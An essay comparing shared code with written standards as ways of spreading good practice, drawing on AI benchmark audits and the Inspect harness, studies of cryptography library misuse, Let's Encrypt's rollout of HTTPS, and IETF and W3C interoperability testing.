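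*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026), the most thorough audit so far, examined eight cybersecurity benchmarks using ten models. One benchmark limited answers to five tokens (word fragments), but the service hosting GPT-5.4 rejected any limit below 16, so every request failed. The model still scored 0.3% because the scorer found a few correct letters in the error messages. With a limit of 16, it scored 81.4%. On another benchmark, a model scored 0.3% or 80.0% for the same answers, depending on whether they had to match the expected text exactly or only begin with it. A third benchmark counted only readable answers, so Gemma-4 scored 100% after giving two readable answers to 1,000 questions, both of them correct.

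These are extreme cases. The choice of rule for extracting answers typically changed scores by only 1.3 points among the models it affected. Similarly, *dQwen3.5* (2026) reran 18 published evaluations in its own harness and typically came within about two points of the original score, though two results were off by roughly 13. So most reimplementations are probably close enough, but a few go badly wrong, and the final percentage doesn't show which ones.

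Berriche and colleagues also provide some of the most direct evidence on whether text or code preserves a method better. They looked for nine settings in each of the eight benchmarks, 72 in all, and could not reproduce 44 of them from the documentation alone. A reader would have had to guess those settings, whereas working code has to give each setting some value, even if nobody chose it deliberately.

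But the value in the code may differ from the one in the paper. The paper for the benchmark CyberMetric specifies some randomness in how the model picks its words, while the published script in effect uses none. For one model, this difference switched 274 of the 500 answers between right and wrong and moved the score by 40 points. A team that followed the paper and a team that ran the script could both claim to have used the published method.

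### Who uses Inspect

Inspect became free to use on 10 May 2024, when the UK government announced it as the first safety-testing platform from a state-backed body to be released for wider use. Later that year, JJ Allaire, who created Inspect and has since founded Meridian Labs, introduced a collection of ready-made tests in *Announcing Inspect Evals*. UK AISI developed the collection with Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. Allaire wrote that one reason for it was that organisations were each writing their own versions of the same benchmarks, with duplicated work and little peer review. He also reported that Inspect had more than 50 contributors. By 2026, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, Inspect had more than 240 contributors and the collection had more than 200 evaluations.

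The best-documented adopter is Apollo Research, a safety organisation that had already built its own harness and run tens of thousands of test samples on it. In November 2024, after a three-month trial, it announced that it would build all new evaluations in Inspect. In *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, the organisation said it expected to lose control over design decisions, wait longer for new features, and possibly spend weeks moving old tests across and finding new bugs.

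Apollo switched to Inspect partly because it had found it "quite painful" to convert its tests for partners who used other software, and hoped that everyone would settle on Inspect. The developers also impressed Apollo by often answering complex questions within hours and adding many features the morning after Apollo asked for them. Such support is a good reason to adopt a tool, but it depends on a small group of people staying that helpful.

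METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, has built a platform called Hawk on top of Inspect. According to METR's *Inspect Hawk*, Inspect provides the tasks, solvers, scorers and sandboxes, while Hawk runs them on rented cloud computers, manages passwords for the models, controls who can see what, and stores the results in a database.

This is good evidence that specialists find Inspect useful, but weaker evidence that it has spread the practice of testing, because Apollo was testing models before it switched. The switch changed only the tool and how easily tests can pass from one organisation to another. Neither case involves an organisation that would otherwise test badly or not at all, and those organisations matter most for spreading the practice.

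The other figures don't fill the gap. A contributor is anyone who changed the code, perhaps only to correct a typo, and one company may employ twenty of them. Download counts include every automatic reinstallation by the same user. UK AISI reports that other government institutions have adopted Inspect but doesn't name them or describe what they do with the results. The OECD catalogue lists no use cases for Inspect, although Apollo and METR plainly use it, so a missing entry there is little evidence that a tool is unused.

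Testimonials can also change meaning when quoted. UK AISI quotes Apollo as citing "features which would take us months to build ourselves", specifically secure sandboxes and interpretability tools (for studying what happens inside a model). In the original, these were features Apollo expected Inspect to add in future.

A better count would show how many organisations run a given test before every release, which version they run, and how often a bad result has delayed one. No public source seems to have this information.

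### Why UK AISI added a written guide

In 2026, after two years of sharing code, UK AISI published its Engineering Playbook, which describes in five layers what an organisation needs around Inspect to run serious evaluations. "Evaluate" is Inspect itself. "Isolate" covers how to contain a test according to how dangerous it is. "Connect" manages and audits calls to the companies that host models, and tracks costs. "Run" is the platform researchers work on, including their machines and data. "Scale" covers the computing power needed to host the largest open models.

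UK AISI says this surrounding work is "rarely documented" and that every team attempting serious evaluation develops it from scratch. METR's experience fits that account, since much of what Hawk adds to Inspect, such as managing access to models and running tests on many machines, is part of this surrounding work.

The Playbook links to open code where it exists, but a shared package can't include everything an evaluator needs to know. How strongly to contain a test depends on the test, and the best way to arrange machines and budgets depends on the organisation. UK AISI had already published guidance in 2025 on other matters that Inspect leaves to its users, including how to assess the reliability of grading models and how to read transcripts of agents' work.

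The developers of one of the most widely shared pieces of evaluation code found that they also needed to write prose, though they were writing for people who had already decided to evaluate models.

### Does a shared harness make results comparable?

A shared harness brings some of the consistency the British government hoped for. Two teams that use Inspect's standard text-matching scorers will both count unreadable answers as wrong, so neither would give Gemma-4 a score of 100% for two correct answers out of 1,000.

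Instead, both would give it 0.2%, which is also misleading. When Berriche and colleagues reran that test with standardised prompts, settings and answer extraction, Gemma-4 scored 70.9%. The model could apparently answer most of the questions, but hadn't presented its answers in a form that the original scorer could read. A reader who saw two teams report 0.2% might well take their agreement as confirmation.

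Inspect has had errors of this kind. Until a release on 16 September 2026, its multiple-choice code marked a right answer wrong if the model put the letter in bold. A model that often used bold would have scored too low at every organisation that relied on that code. The MMLU leaderboard had the same problem on a larger scale, because it ranked every model using one program and therefore one debatable method.

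Fixing a shared scorer also means that scores from before and after the change are no longer comparable. UK AISI published 26 releases of Inspect between 2 September and 31 October 2026. Most of the changes were unrelated to scoring, but some affected it. For example, when several graders' votes tied, Inspect used to break the tie by the order in which the user had listed the graders. It now leaves the answer unscored. Saying that a team "used Inspect" is therefore incomplete without the version number, and even that may not be enough, since METR, for example, runs its own slightly modified copies on its servers.

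Zhang and colleagues accept that models can be validly compared using one standard scaffold. But they argue that any standard contains design choices that suit some models better than others, so the ranking holds only for that scaffold. They would also allow researchers to vary the scaffold deliberately and report how much the results change. In either case, they want researchers to disclose the scaffolds they used.

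Disclosure takes little effort in the refusal example. If the tester reports 150 refusals, 30 partial answers and 20 full answers, readers can calculate a refusal rate of 75% or 90%, depending on whether they count partial answers as refusals. Inspect's logs can hold the information needed for these counts, but only if the grading rule separates partial answers from the rest, and partial credit is off by default.

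Inspect's default for choosing a grader is harder to defend, because if the tester forgets to name one, the model being tested grades its own answers. The same flaw that leads a model to write a harmful answer may lead it to grade that answer as acceptable. Inspect can stop with an error when no grader is named, but the user has to turn that check on.

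## Cryptography libraries and certificates: making the safe choice the default

Inspect's default grader is a recent example of a problem that cryptographers have studied for much longer. Good encryption code has been free for decades, and researchers have repeatedly counted how many of its users make mistakes with it.

### Good code, badly used

For *An Empirical Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Android Applications*, Egele, Brumley and colleagues (2013) downloaded 145,095 apps from Google's app store in mid-2012. About 15,000 of them used Android's cryptography functions, and the researchers' program could analyse 11,748 of those for violations of six rules. It found that 10,327 apps (88%) broke at least one.

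| Mistake | Apps |
|---|---|
| Using ECB mode because it was the default | 5,656 |
| Writing the encryption key into the app | 3,644 |
| Choosing ECB mode explicitly | 2,000 |
| Using the same starting value for every message | 1,932 |
| Using too few rounds to turn a password into a key | 1,636 |
| Starting the random number generator from a constant | 1,629 |
| Using a constant "salt" with passwords | 1,574 |

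These mistakes are in how developers use encryption, not in the algorithms themselves. ECB mode encrypts each block of data separately, so identical blocks come out identical and an eavesdropper can see where the data repeats. A salt is a random value that stops attackers from preparing a dictionary of passwords in advance, and a constant salt doesn't stop them.

If a developer requested "AES", a strong algorithm, without naming a mode, Android used ECB. Nearly three-quarters of the apps that used ECB got it through this default, which the documentation didn't mention.

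A safer default would have helped less than this suggests. Using ECB was the only mistake in 3,033 apps, so at least 7,294 apps, or 62% of the total, would have broken some other rule anyway. The second most common mistake was using a key that anyone can extract from the app. Defaults don't affect this, because the developer has to supply the key.

A warning in the documentation doesn't seem to have been enough either. The random number generator was the only function in the study whose documentation explained how to use it safely, and 1,629 apps still misused it. Egele and colleagues don't report how many apps set the starting value correctly, so we can't tell whether the warning helped.

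One password manager shows how hard it was to use encryption safely, even for a developer who was trying to. Its first versions used ECB mode. Over two years, the developer switched to a better mode but used the same starting value every time, then switched to random starting values but took them from a generator not meant for cryptography.

Egele and colleagues suggested changing the default but warned that it would be difficult. If "AES" meant a different mode, programs that relied on the old meaning could no longer read their own files. Twelve years later, *From base cases to backdoors* (Olaiya and Nadkarni, 2025) still describes Java's standard cryptography interface as using ECB when a developer specifies only "AES". A bad default in shared code can therefore remain for many years after people discover that it is bad.

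### How far to trust the 88%

A later study, *To Fix or Not to Fix* (Wickert, Baumgärtner and colleagues, 2022), also found a misuse rate of 88%. It checked 936 open-source Java projects, and 185 of the 210 that used cryptography misused it. The match is probably a coincidence, since *Detecting Misuse of Security APIs* (2023), a review of this research, reports rates from 25% to 100% for Android apps.

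These counts probably overstate the danger. Wickert and colleagues rated only about 43% of the misuses as highly severe and found that some were harmless in context. *Towards Precise Reporting of Cryptographic Misuses* traces part of the earlier totals to avoidable false alarms in the checking tools. In another study, described in Help Net Security's *Popular Android apps are rife with cryptographic vulnerabilities*, researchers took 28 apps apart by hand and found 14 open to attack.

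The tools also miss real mistakes. Olaiya and Nadkarni tested popular checkers on 23 basic ways of writing a cryptographic call, 12 of which none of the checkers could handle. They also found code that seemed designed to get past a check, such as code that displays a recommended mode while using ECB. So an automatic check can lead some developers to hide a problem instead of fixing it.

*A Measurement Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Embodied AI Mobile Applications* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the newest count of this kind and covers 507 apps that control robots, drones and similar devices. The study's program flagged 12,975 misuses, and analysts confirmed 197 of the 244 they checked by hand. A few apps account for a large share of the total, which Li and colleagues suggest may come partly from shared code.

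### One call instead of nine steps

Some cryptographers concluded that libraries were asking developers to make too many decisions. Bernstein, Lange and Schwabe (2012), in *The security impact of a new cryptographic library*, list nine steps that a sender typically goes through to encrypt a message and prove who sent it. In simplified pseudocode, with capitals for everything the developer has to choose, the process looks like this:

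```
message_key = random_bytes(LENGTH)
body        = encrypt(message, message_key, CIPHER, MODE, STARTING_VALUE)
digest      = hash(body, HASH)
signature   = sign(digest, my_secret_key, SIGNATURE_PADDING)
header      = encrypt(message_key + digest + signature,
                      their_public_key, ENCRYPTION_PADDING)
send(header + STARTING_VALUE + body)
```

A developer can make all seven choices correctly and still forget the signature. The program will appear to work, but the recipient won't be able to tell whether someone changed the message on the way.

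The authors' own library, NaCl (pronounced "salt"), replaces all this with one call:

```
nonce = number_never_used_before()
box   = crypto_box(message, nonce, their_public_key, my_secret_key)
send(nonce + box)
```

The NaCl call always encrypts and authenticates. The developer can't pick a weak algorithm because NaCl has exactly one default combination for each job, as Bernstein, van Gastel and colleagues (2014) explain. Libsodium, a widely used library based on NaCl, works the same way.

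A library can also protect its users from attacks they have never heard of. In 2005, researchers recovered the key to an encrypted hard disk in 65 milliseconds by observing how the encryption program affected the computer's memory cache. The attack worked because almost all AES code used lookup tables, following the original AES proposal's recommendation. NaCl prevents this kind of attack by never using secret data to decide which memory address to read.

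Calling a library "high-level" doesn't guarantee any of this. Bernstein, Lange and Schwabe compare NaCl with an older library, cryptlib, which also advertised simplicity. The first example in cryptlib's manual needs six calls and doesn't authenticate the message. It also leaves out, "for clarity", error checks that the manual requires elsewhere, so anyone who copied the example would have left them out too.

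NaCl still requires the developer to supply the nonce, a number that must never repeat with the same keys, because applications need different kinds. For example, a counter lets the recipient reject old messages that an attacker resends, but it also reveals how many messages came before.

Developers also have to keep the secret key secret. Li and colleagues found that every copy of a four-legged robot's app contained the same key. A nearby attacker could use it to read the owner's Wi-Fi password, join the network and send the robot commands. An app that used NaCl but included its secret key in every copy would be no safer.

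### Testing the libraries on real developers

NaCl's designers argued that simplicity would prevent mistakes, but didn't test this claim on developers. *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs* (Acar, Backes and colleagues, 2017) tested it on Python programmers recruited from the code-sharing site GitHub. The study assigned each programmer to one of five libraries, at first purely at random and later with more people sent to the groups with the most dropouts. The developers of cryptography.io, Keyczar and PyNaCl (a Python version of libsodium) claim that their libraries are easy to use, while those of PyCrypto and M2Crypto don't.

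About half the participants worked on symmetric encryption, where the same key locks and unlocks the data. They had to create a key, store it in a password-protected file, and encrypt and decrypt some text. The others had to do similar tasks with public and private keys, and also check whether a website's certificate was valid. All of them were told to imagine they were protecting researchers in dangerous places, so they knew that security mattered.

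A solution counted as functional if it ran and completed the task. A functional solution counted as secure only if every relevant choice was acceptable. The share of functional solutions ranged from 14% for public-key tasks in Keyczar to 90% for symmetric tasks in cryptography.io, with PyNaCl at 88%.

Solutions written with the simpler libraries were much more likely to be secure. On symmetric tasks, the odds that a functional solution was secure were about 11 times as high with PyNaCl as with PyCrypto, 19 times as high with cryptography.io and 25 times as high with Keyczar.

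| Library | People | Weak algorithm | Weak mode | Constant starting value | Home-made method for turning a password into a key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyCrypto | 41 | 17 | 23 | 29 | 11 |
| M2Crypto | 20 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| cryptography.io | 39 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Keyczar | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PyNaCl | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 |

The first three kinds of error, all from the encryption task, did not occur with the three simpler libraries. The last column covers the key-storage task. PyNaCl had no function for turning a password into a key, so 17 of its 29 users invented their own methods, which Acar and colleagues judged insecure. Cryptography.io had a similar weakness. It has a simple layer for common jobs and a complex one for everything else, and its large advantage over PyCrypto almost vanished on public-key tasks, which mostly needed the complex layer.

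Keyczar's results show why a measure of fidelity should include people who never get a practice working. Its users produced 23 functional solutions, of which 18 (78%) were secure. But they attempted 91 tasks, so only 20% of attempts ended in a secure solution. Even that figure overstates Keyczar's success, because it leaves out everyone who quit early, and quitting was more common with Keyczar than with PyCrypto. Of the 1,571 people who agreed to take part across all the libraries, the analysis covers 256.

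### What the documentation did

Keyczar's main problem was its documentation, an 11-page report with a few abbreviated examples. PyCrypto was harder to use safely, but participants preferred it and got more of their code working with it. Participants who pasted in code had about three times the odds of producing a working solution.

People who pasted code also adopted its security choices. Eleven PyCrypto users protected their stored keys with DES, an obsolete algorithm, and nine of them cited blog posts or forum answers that contained insecure code. M2Crypto's own documentation had no examples, but the top search results for it happened to use AES, and none of its users picked a weak algorithm.

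Users could also misuse an example that came without an explanation. Cryptography.io's documentation gave an example with a random salt but didn't explain why randomness mattered, and ten of its users replaced the salt with a constant.

Of the 396 functional solutions, 78 (20%) were insecure even though the participant believed they were secure.

The experiment supports shared code over written advice for decisions that the code makes for developers. For everything else, the documentation still mattered a great deal. Each library came with its own documentation, so Acar and colleagues couldn't fully separate its effect from that of the code. Every group also had a library to work with, so the experiment can't show how developers would have done with a written standard alone.

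A newer experiment kept the library the same and changed only the accompanying material, although the programmers were AI models. In *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes*, Lu, Spero and colleagues (2026) asked two models to write Java programs for 12 security tasks. Given only the task, GPT-5.5 misused the security functions in 36.6% of its valid programs and Llama 3.3 in 58.5%. GPT-5.5 ran with its reasoning switched off, so current models in normal use may well do better.

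The researchers then gave the models relevant passages from a collection of documentation, guidance, code examples and descriptions of common mistakes. With the three best search methods, misuse fell to 6–14% for GPT-5.5 and 26–30% for Llama.

Llama did best with code examples, and GPT-5.5 did best with short prose descriptions of common mistakes. With those descriptions, Lu and colleagues detected no misuse in GPT-5.5's 1,016 valid programs. The descriptions came from the same earlier study as the marking criteria, so the prompt in effect contained the marking scheme, which makes the result less impressive.

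Still, written guidance seems to work much better when the reader gets the right passage at the right moment and applies it every time. The Android developers had documentation too, but many may never have opened it, and some of what they needed wasn't there. Clear written guidance may become more effective if AI models write more of the code that calls these libraries. Simple libraries would still help, since *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (2026) found that AI-written code repeats people's old mistakes and also calls functions that don't exist.

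### How Let's Encrypt automated certificates

Unlike the developers in Acar's experiment, many website owners hadn't already decided to encrypt anything. HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's basic protocol, requires a certificate, which is a signed file that links a site's name to its public key. Owners usually had to buy one from a company called a certificate authority, install it by hand and remember to replace it before it expired.

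Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority that issues free certificates without human involvement, opened to the public in December 2015. A program on the web server, called the *client*, requests a certificate for a domain such as example.org. Let's Encrypt replies with a random token, and the client places a file containing it at an agreed address on the site. Let's Encrypt then fetches the file. Correct contents show that whoever runs the client controls the site, so Let's Encrypt signs a certificate for the site's public key and the client installs it. The standard certificate lasts 90 days, and the client normally repeats the process after about 60.

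This exchange follows a written standard called ACME. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, issued the final text as RFC 8555 in March 2019, more than three years after Let's Encrypt opened. Until then, the service and its clients used drafts of the standard. The best-known client, Certbot, comes from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and can also change the web server's settings for the owner. Some web servers, such as Caddy, obtain certificates by default.

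Working code spread the practice first, but the written protocol was still useful. Because the protocol is public, people have written many different clients, and other certificate authorities have adopted it. A website owner who wants to leave Let's Encrypt can often keep the same software and point it at another authority.

### Why HTTPS spread

When Let's Encrypt opened, Firefox loaded about 40% of pages over HTTPS. The share reached about half in January 2017, 58% in June 2017 and 81% in February 2020, by which time Let's Encrypt had issued a billion certificates.

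Companies took other steps to spread HTTPS in the same years. Google began to favour HTTPS sites in its search results in August 2014, though it described this as a minor signal that affected fewer than 1% of searches. The following month Cloudflare, which relays traffic between websites and their visitors, switched on free HTTPS for its customers. WordPress.com did the same for more than a million sites with their own domain names in April 2016, using Let's Encrypt. Google's Chrome browser started to label unencrypted pages "not secure" in January 2017 if they asked for passwords or card numbers, and extended the label to all unencrypted pages in July 2018.

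Chrome's labels can't explain all of the ten-point rise from the end of 2015 to January 2017, because it came before they appeared. Some owners may have acted early, since Google had announced the labels in September 2016. Most pages were still unencrypted when Let's Encrypt opened, more than a year after the search signal was introduced, so the signal wasn't enough on its own. Price can't have been the only obstacle either, because at least one authority already offered free certificates to people willing to go through the steps by hand.

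It's harder to tell how much the warnings added. HTTPS gained roughly three-quarters of a percentage point a month both before January 2017 and between June 2017 and February 2020. But fewer unencrypted pages remained in the later period, and those were presumably harder to convert. As a share of the pages still unencrypted, monthly conversions rose by more than half. This is consistent with warnings pushing reluctant owners to act, but hosting companies were also moving customers to HTTPS throughout, and these figures can't separate the two effects.

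Measuring adoption by page loads also gives most weight to large sites, which could always afford certificates and engineers. Let's Encrypt probably made more difference to small sites, many of which get very few page loads. Its effect is also hard to separate from that of hosting companies, since WordPress.com could convert a million domains at once partly because it could request the certificates automatically. Most plausibly, automation made mass adoption easy, hosting companies switched sites over without their customers' involvement, and browsers penalized sites that didn't switch.

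### Would the same approach work for AI safety tests?

Three conditions helped HTTPS spread. A computer could check control of a domain in seconds at almost no cost, everyone agreed on what a correct result looked like, and browsers and hosting companies could push site owners who would otherwise have done nothing.

AI safety testing partly meets the condition that checks be cheap and automatic. Most companies can afford to run a test like StrongREJECT, but tests in which an agent works through a long task cost more, and somebody has to set up a safe environment for them.

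In AI safety, people mostly don't agree on the right answer. Let's Encrypt either finds the correct token or doesn't, but graders of refusal tests still disagree about how to score partial answers. A shared default wouldn't settle which graders are right.

AI developers also face less pressure than website owners did. The EU has postponed its duties for high-risk systems, and people get no equivalent of a browser warning when a developer skips its tests. Companies that rent out models could, like WordPress.com, switch on protections for all their customers. This would suit content filters better than tests, because a filter can work without the customer's involvement, but someone still has to act on a bad test result.

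HTTPS also benefited from the narrow scope of its certificates. A certificate shows that a site's operator controls the domain, but not that the operator is honest, so fraudsters can get one too. A similarly narrow check for AI would confirm that a developer had run a named version of a named test on the model it released and had published the result. Software could verify most of this, with a yes-or-no answer. The check would not show that the model was safe, but it would give customers and regulators something definite to ask for.

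## Standards tested against working code: the web and AI benchmarks

Programmers could write many different clients for Let's Encrypt because the ACME standard was precise enough to work from. Standards bodies for the internet and the web have long tried to check for that precision by having several teams write programs from the same text and then comparing whether the programs agree. AI testers have so far copied only parts of this method.

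### Rough consensus and running code

In *Running Code*, Huston (2021) traces the idea to a contest between two ways of connecting computers. In the 1980s, ISO and the IEC were developing a family of network standards called OSI, which many governments wrote into their purchasing rules. The US defence research agency had paid for a working version of the rival internet protocols, TCP/IP, which programmers at Berkeley gave away with their Unix operating system. Customers took the free code, and according to Huston, computer makers even helped public agencies write excuses for not buying OSI.

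In this case, free code clearly beat OSI, a written standard with government backing, but OSI was a weak competitor. Huston, who comes from the TCP/IP side, describes some of the OSI texts as so muddled that people couldn't agree on what they meant. TCP/IP also had written specifications.

In 1992, Dave Clark of MIT summed up the method of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) as "rough consensus and running code". In *The Internet Standards Process*, Bradner (1996) set out what "running code" meant. A specification started as a Proposed Standard, which usually required no code. To reach the next level, it needed at least two independent implementations, from different code bases, that worked together. The rule covered every optional feature, and the specification's authors had to remove any that two implementations hadn't demonstrated.

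Suppose that a specification requires each message to begin with a byte giving its length. One team counts only the text, so its program puts a 5 in front of "hello". Another team also counts the length byte and would have put a 6. When its program receives the first team's message, it reads five bytes in total and displays "hell". Each program works with copies of itself, and a reviewer could reread the requirement without noticing its second meaning. The problem appears only when two teams that worked independently connect their programs. If the second team had borrowed the first team's code, the programs would have agreed and the text would still be ambiguous.

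The tests can also find ordinary bugs in the programs, as Dusseault pointed out in guidance for the IETF. But they can't show how a protocol will behave on a network of billions of devices, which people learn only by using it.

Few specifications took the formal test. *Reducing the Standards Track to Two Maturity Levels* (Housley, Crocker and Burger, 2011) merged the upper two of the three levels to make advancement easier. An Internet Standard now needs two independent implementations that work together and are in wide use. The specification must also have no known errors that would stop a new implementation from working with existing ones. The IETF no longer asks for a formal report on the tests, because it accepts wide use as proof that the implementations work together.

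That didn't help much. By Huston's count in August 2021, only 122 of the IETF's 4,832 standards-track documents (2.5%) were Internet Standards or parts of one, and 79% were still Proposed Standards. ACME is also a Proposed Standard. Salz and Bradner (2026), a draft that would replace both sets of rules, still usually requires no code at the first level.

Some of the testing happens informally instead. Huston reports that the IETF's group on routing between networks commonly asks for implementations before it approves a text, but some makers of domain-name software refuse to write any code until the text is published. The IETF's record therefore supports testing specifications in code more than it supports formally requiring such tests, a requirement most authors never got round to meeting.

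### Web SQL: when everyone used the same code

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes many of the web's standards, had a similar rule, and it helped stop work on a popular feature.

Around 2009, Apple and Google wanted to let websites store data on a visitor's device, as phone apps could. Lawson (2014) describes in *Web SQL Database* how they took SQLite, a free database that phone developers already liked, and let web pages send it commands in SQL, the usual language for databases. Safari, Chrome and Opera offered the feature.

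SQL has many dialects, so a standard would have to state which commands a browser must accept and what each one does. *Web SQL Database* (Hickson, 2010) instead required browsers to implement "the SQL dialect supported by Sqlite 3.6.19", and its reference entry for SQL reads "The precise dialect has not yet been specified." In November 2010, the W3C announced that work on the specification had stopped, because everyone interested had used SQLite and the standard needed several independent implementations.

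The agreement between the three browsers was no evidence that the specification was clear, because they all ran the same database and would have treated a command the same way however badly the specification described it. Nobody had much reason to write the missing description, since describing a database language is slow work and programmers could find out what a command did by running it. The better and more popular a piece of shared code is, the less anyone gains by describing it or building a second version.

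Maynard (2011) called the outcome "a catastrophic failure of the W3C process", arguing that the feature had died because SQLite was too good. In the same email discussion, Aryeh Gregor argued more fully that SQLite was in the public domain and ran on every major operating system, so no company could use it to lock anybody in. Requiring two implementations is a way to get competition and avoid lock-in, but free code might achieve much of that with only one. Gregor conceded that relying on a single implementation would stifle innovation in the long run.

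Sicking (2011), a browser developer, replied with practical objections. Any hostile website could send commands to the database, so browsers had to install SQLite's security fixes promptly. But SQLite's developers didn't promise that a new version would treat every command as the old one had. Website owners can't test a new version before their sites start using it, as the makers of ordinary programs can, because visitors update their browsers whenever they like. Browser makers would also be stuck with SQLite if something better came along, and some refused to include it for legal reasons.

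Google later ran into the first of these problems. It kept Web SQL in Chrome for years before removing it in version 119. Chrome for Developers' *Deprecating Web SQL* explains that Chrome needed newer versions of SQLite for security, but the specification required it to behave exactly like version 3.6.19. Google now encourages websites to bring their own database as a package, such as SQLite. Each site then decides when to change versions, which addresses Sicking's objection.

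The rule wasn't the only reason Web SQL failed. Mozilla's *Beyond HTML5* (2010) also called the design inelegant, and Mozilla and Microsoft both preferred an alternative called IndexedDB. Mozilla said it might build IndexedDB on SQLite too. Sharing that code was fine because the IndexedDB standard describes what a website will see without referring to SQLite, so another browser maker can build it on something else.

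Many AI benchmarks resemble Web SQL in this respect. Berriche and colleagues couldn't find most of the settings they looked for in the documentation, so anyone who wants those settings has to copy the code. If ten laboratories run the same package and get matching scores, they confirm that it installs properly but don't test whether another laboratory could write its own version from the written description.

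### A shared set of tests

A *conformance test* checks whether an implementation does what a standard requires. Browser makers share a large collection of them called web-platform-tests.

web-platform-tests' *Test Suite Design* describes one kind of test as two web pages that must look identical. To test a new way of positioning a box, for example, an engineer could use the new feature to place a green box on one page, then show the expected result on the other by putting the same box in the same place with an older, reliable method. Software opens both pages in a browser and compares them. Other tests are short programs that check whether the browser's functions behave as expected.

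Anyone can submit a test through GitHub, and reviewers check it. Engineers at the browser companies also contribute the tests they write for their own work. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, sends tests that engineers add to a shared folder to the public collection within 24 hours, according to *web platform tests* in its documentation. A test written for Chrome therefore soon becomes a test of Firefox and Safari too. Automated systems regularly run the collection in several browsers, and the testing project publishes the results on wpt.fyi.

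Since 2021, browser companies have used these tests for a yearly project now called Interop. Apple, Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and the software company Igalia choose features to fix from proposals that anyone can submit. According to Kardell and Meyer of Igalia, the group drops any proposal that has no tests. *Interop 2026* (web.dev, 2026) says the pass rates appear on a public dashboard.

Mozilla's *Launching Interop 2025* (2025) explains that the main score is the share of the chosen tests that *all* the major browsers pass. This is stricter than an average. If four browsers each pass 98% of the tests, the joint score could be anywhere from 92%, if they all fail different tests, to 98%, if they all fail the same ones. At the end of 2024, each browser engine passed about 98%, and the joint score was 95%.

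WebKit's *The success of Interop 2024!* reports that the score rose from 46% to 95% in 2024, and that earlier years had ended between 83% and 87%. Mozilla's *Launching Interop 2026* (2026) reports a rise from 25% to 95% in 2025. WebKit's *Interop 2025* gives 29% and 97%, but its final figure is for preview versions of the browsers. The score drops every January because the group picks new features, not because browsers get worse.

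These rises overstate the effect of the tests, since the companies choose features they have already agreed to work on. Web addresses are a more informative case. The standard sets out in detail how browsers should read them, yet all the browsers together passed less than 80% of its tests. After the group made web addresses a priority, the figure rose to 94.5%. The detailed text had left a fair amount of disagreement between some of the world's most capable software companies, and they removed most of it once they had shared tests, a public score and a promise to one another to fix the failures. Nobody can say how much each of these contributed.

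Tests can also be wrong. During 2025, Mozilla found that a browser could score well on the tests for two of the chosen features and still behave differently from other browsers. Some tests were missing, and others contradicted the standard, which usually happens when someone bases a test on one browser's behavior instead of the specification. Mozilla reported the problems to the groups that write the standards, who made the texts less ambiguous, and the tests improved as well. The work delayed the features in Firefox. When a standard has a written text, several implementations and a set of tests, a mistake in any one of them tends to show up as a disagreement with the others.

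However, the method needs several independent implementations, and the web has few left. The four browsers in the Interop score use only three engines, the programs that turn code into a page. Chrome and Edge use Google's Blink, Safari uses Apple's WebKit, and Firefox uses Mozilla's Gecko. Opera and Microsoft replaced their own engines with Google's. Blink began in 2013 as a fork of WebKit, so if Mozilla stopped developing Gecko, the two remaining engines would have a common origin. A feature could still pass in two implementations, but their agreement might come partly from inherited code.

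### What AI projects have joined together

MLCommons, an industry consortium also known for benchmarks of computing speed, has come fairly close to combining a document, code and tests in AILuminate, a benchmark it released in December 2024. The document lists 12 categories of hazard, from violent crime to defamation and bad specialist advice, and describes what counts as an unacceptable answer in each. Version 1.0 had 24,000 prompts, half for practice and half hidden. ModelBench, the program that runs the benchmark, is open source, and anyone can download 1,200 of the practice prompts.

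The grading is less open. MLCommons grades official results with a private combination of models, while members of the public who run ModelBench get Meta's Llama Guard. They can try the method but can't reproduce an official grade. Outsiders also can't write a second version of the official grader to check whether the two agree.

The grades are also relative. A model is "Good" if it gives 0.5 to 1.5 times as many unacceptable answers as a reference based on smaller open models. If the reference fails on 1% of prompts, a model that fails on 1.4%, or 168 of 12,000 hidden prompts, is still "Good". Only the top grade, "Excellent", has a fixed limit, of 0.1% unacceptable answers. The first results covered models from companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. But MLCommons can test a model without its developer adopting the benchmark, so these results don't show which companies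 use it.

Singapore's government took a broader approach with AI Verify, which it introduced in 2022 and released as open source in 2023. Its framework covers 11 principles, such as transparency and human oversight. For most of them, a company answers questions about its procedures and points to evidence. The software tests fairness, robustness and explainability (whether people can tell what led to a decision), then puts the answers and test results into one report. It was built for conventional models, such as those that decide on loans, rather than for chatbots. The combined report suits practices that are partly organisational, but AI Verify sets no pass mark, so two companies can both complete it with very different results. Early participants included Google, Microsoft, Singapore Airlines and the bank DBS.

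In 2024, the foundation that now manages AI Verify released Project Moonshot, software that runs existing benchmarks and attacks on a language model or an application built on one. In 2025, the foundation ran a trial that matched 17 organisations using AI with 16 specialist testers. One of the main lessons was that organisations need tests designed for their own use of AI, because a general benchmark may miss what matters to a particular hospital or bank.

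NIST began with a written document, its draft guidance on automated benchmarks, which covers how to choose and run a benchmark and how to analyse and report the results. The guidance is voluntary and meant for anyone who evaluates language models, so nobody knows how many people use it. It has no conformance tests for checking whether an evaluator has followed it properly.

The IETF's old rule would be a good way to find the gaps in such a document. NIST could give two teams the same written description of a refusal test, have each write its own code without contacting the other, and run both programs on one model. It should compare the results answer by answer, because two programs can report the same refusal rate while disagreeing about which answers were refusals. Where the programs differ, NIST would know which sentence to rewrite. This costs roughly twice as much as writing one program,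 so it makes more sense for a few widely used tests than for every benchmark.

### When nobody agrees on the right answer

A browser test, like Let's Encrypt's check for a token, has an expected result that people can agree on in advance. No standard contains an answer to "Is this model safe enough to release?" that software could compare with the model's behaviour. The acceptable number of bad answers depends on who will use the model, what harm those answers could do and who gets to decide.

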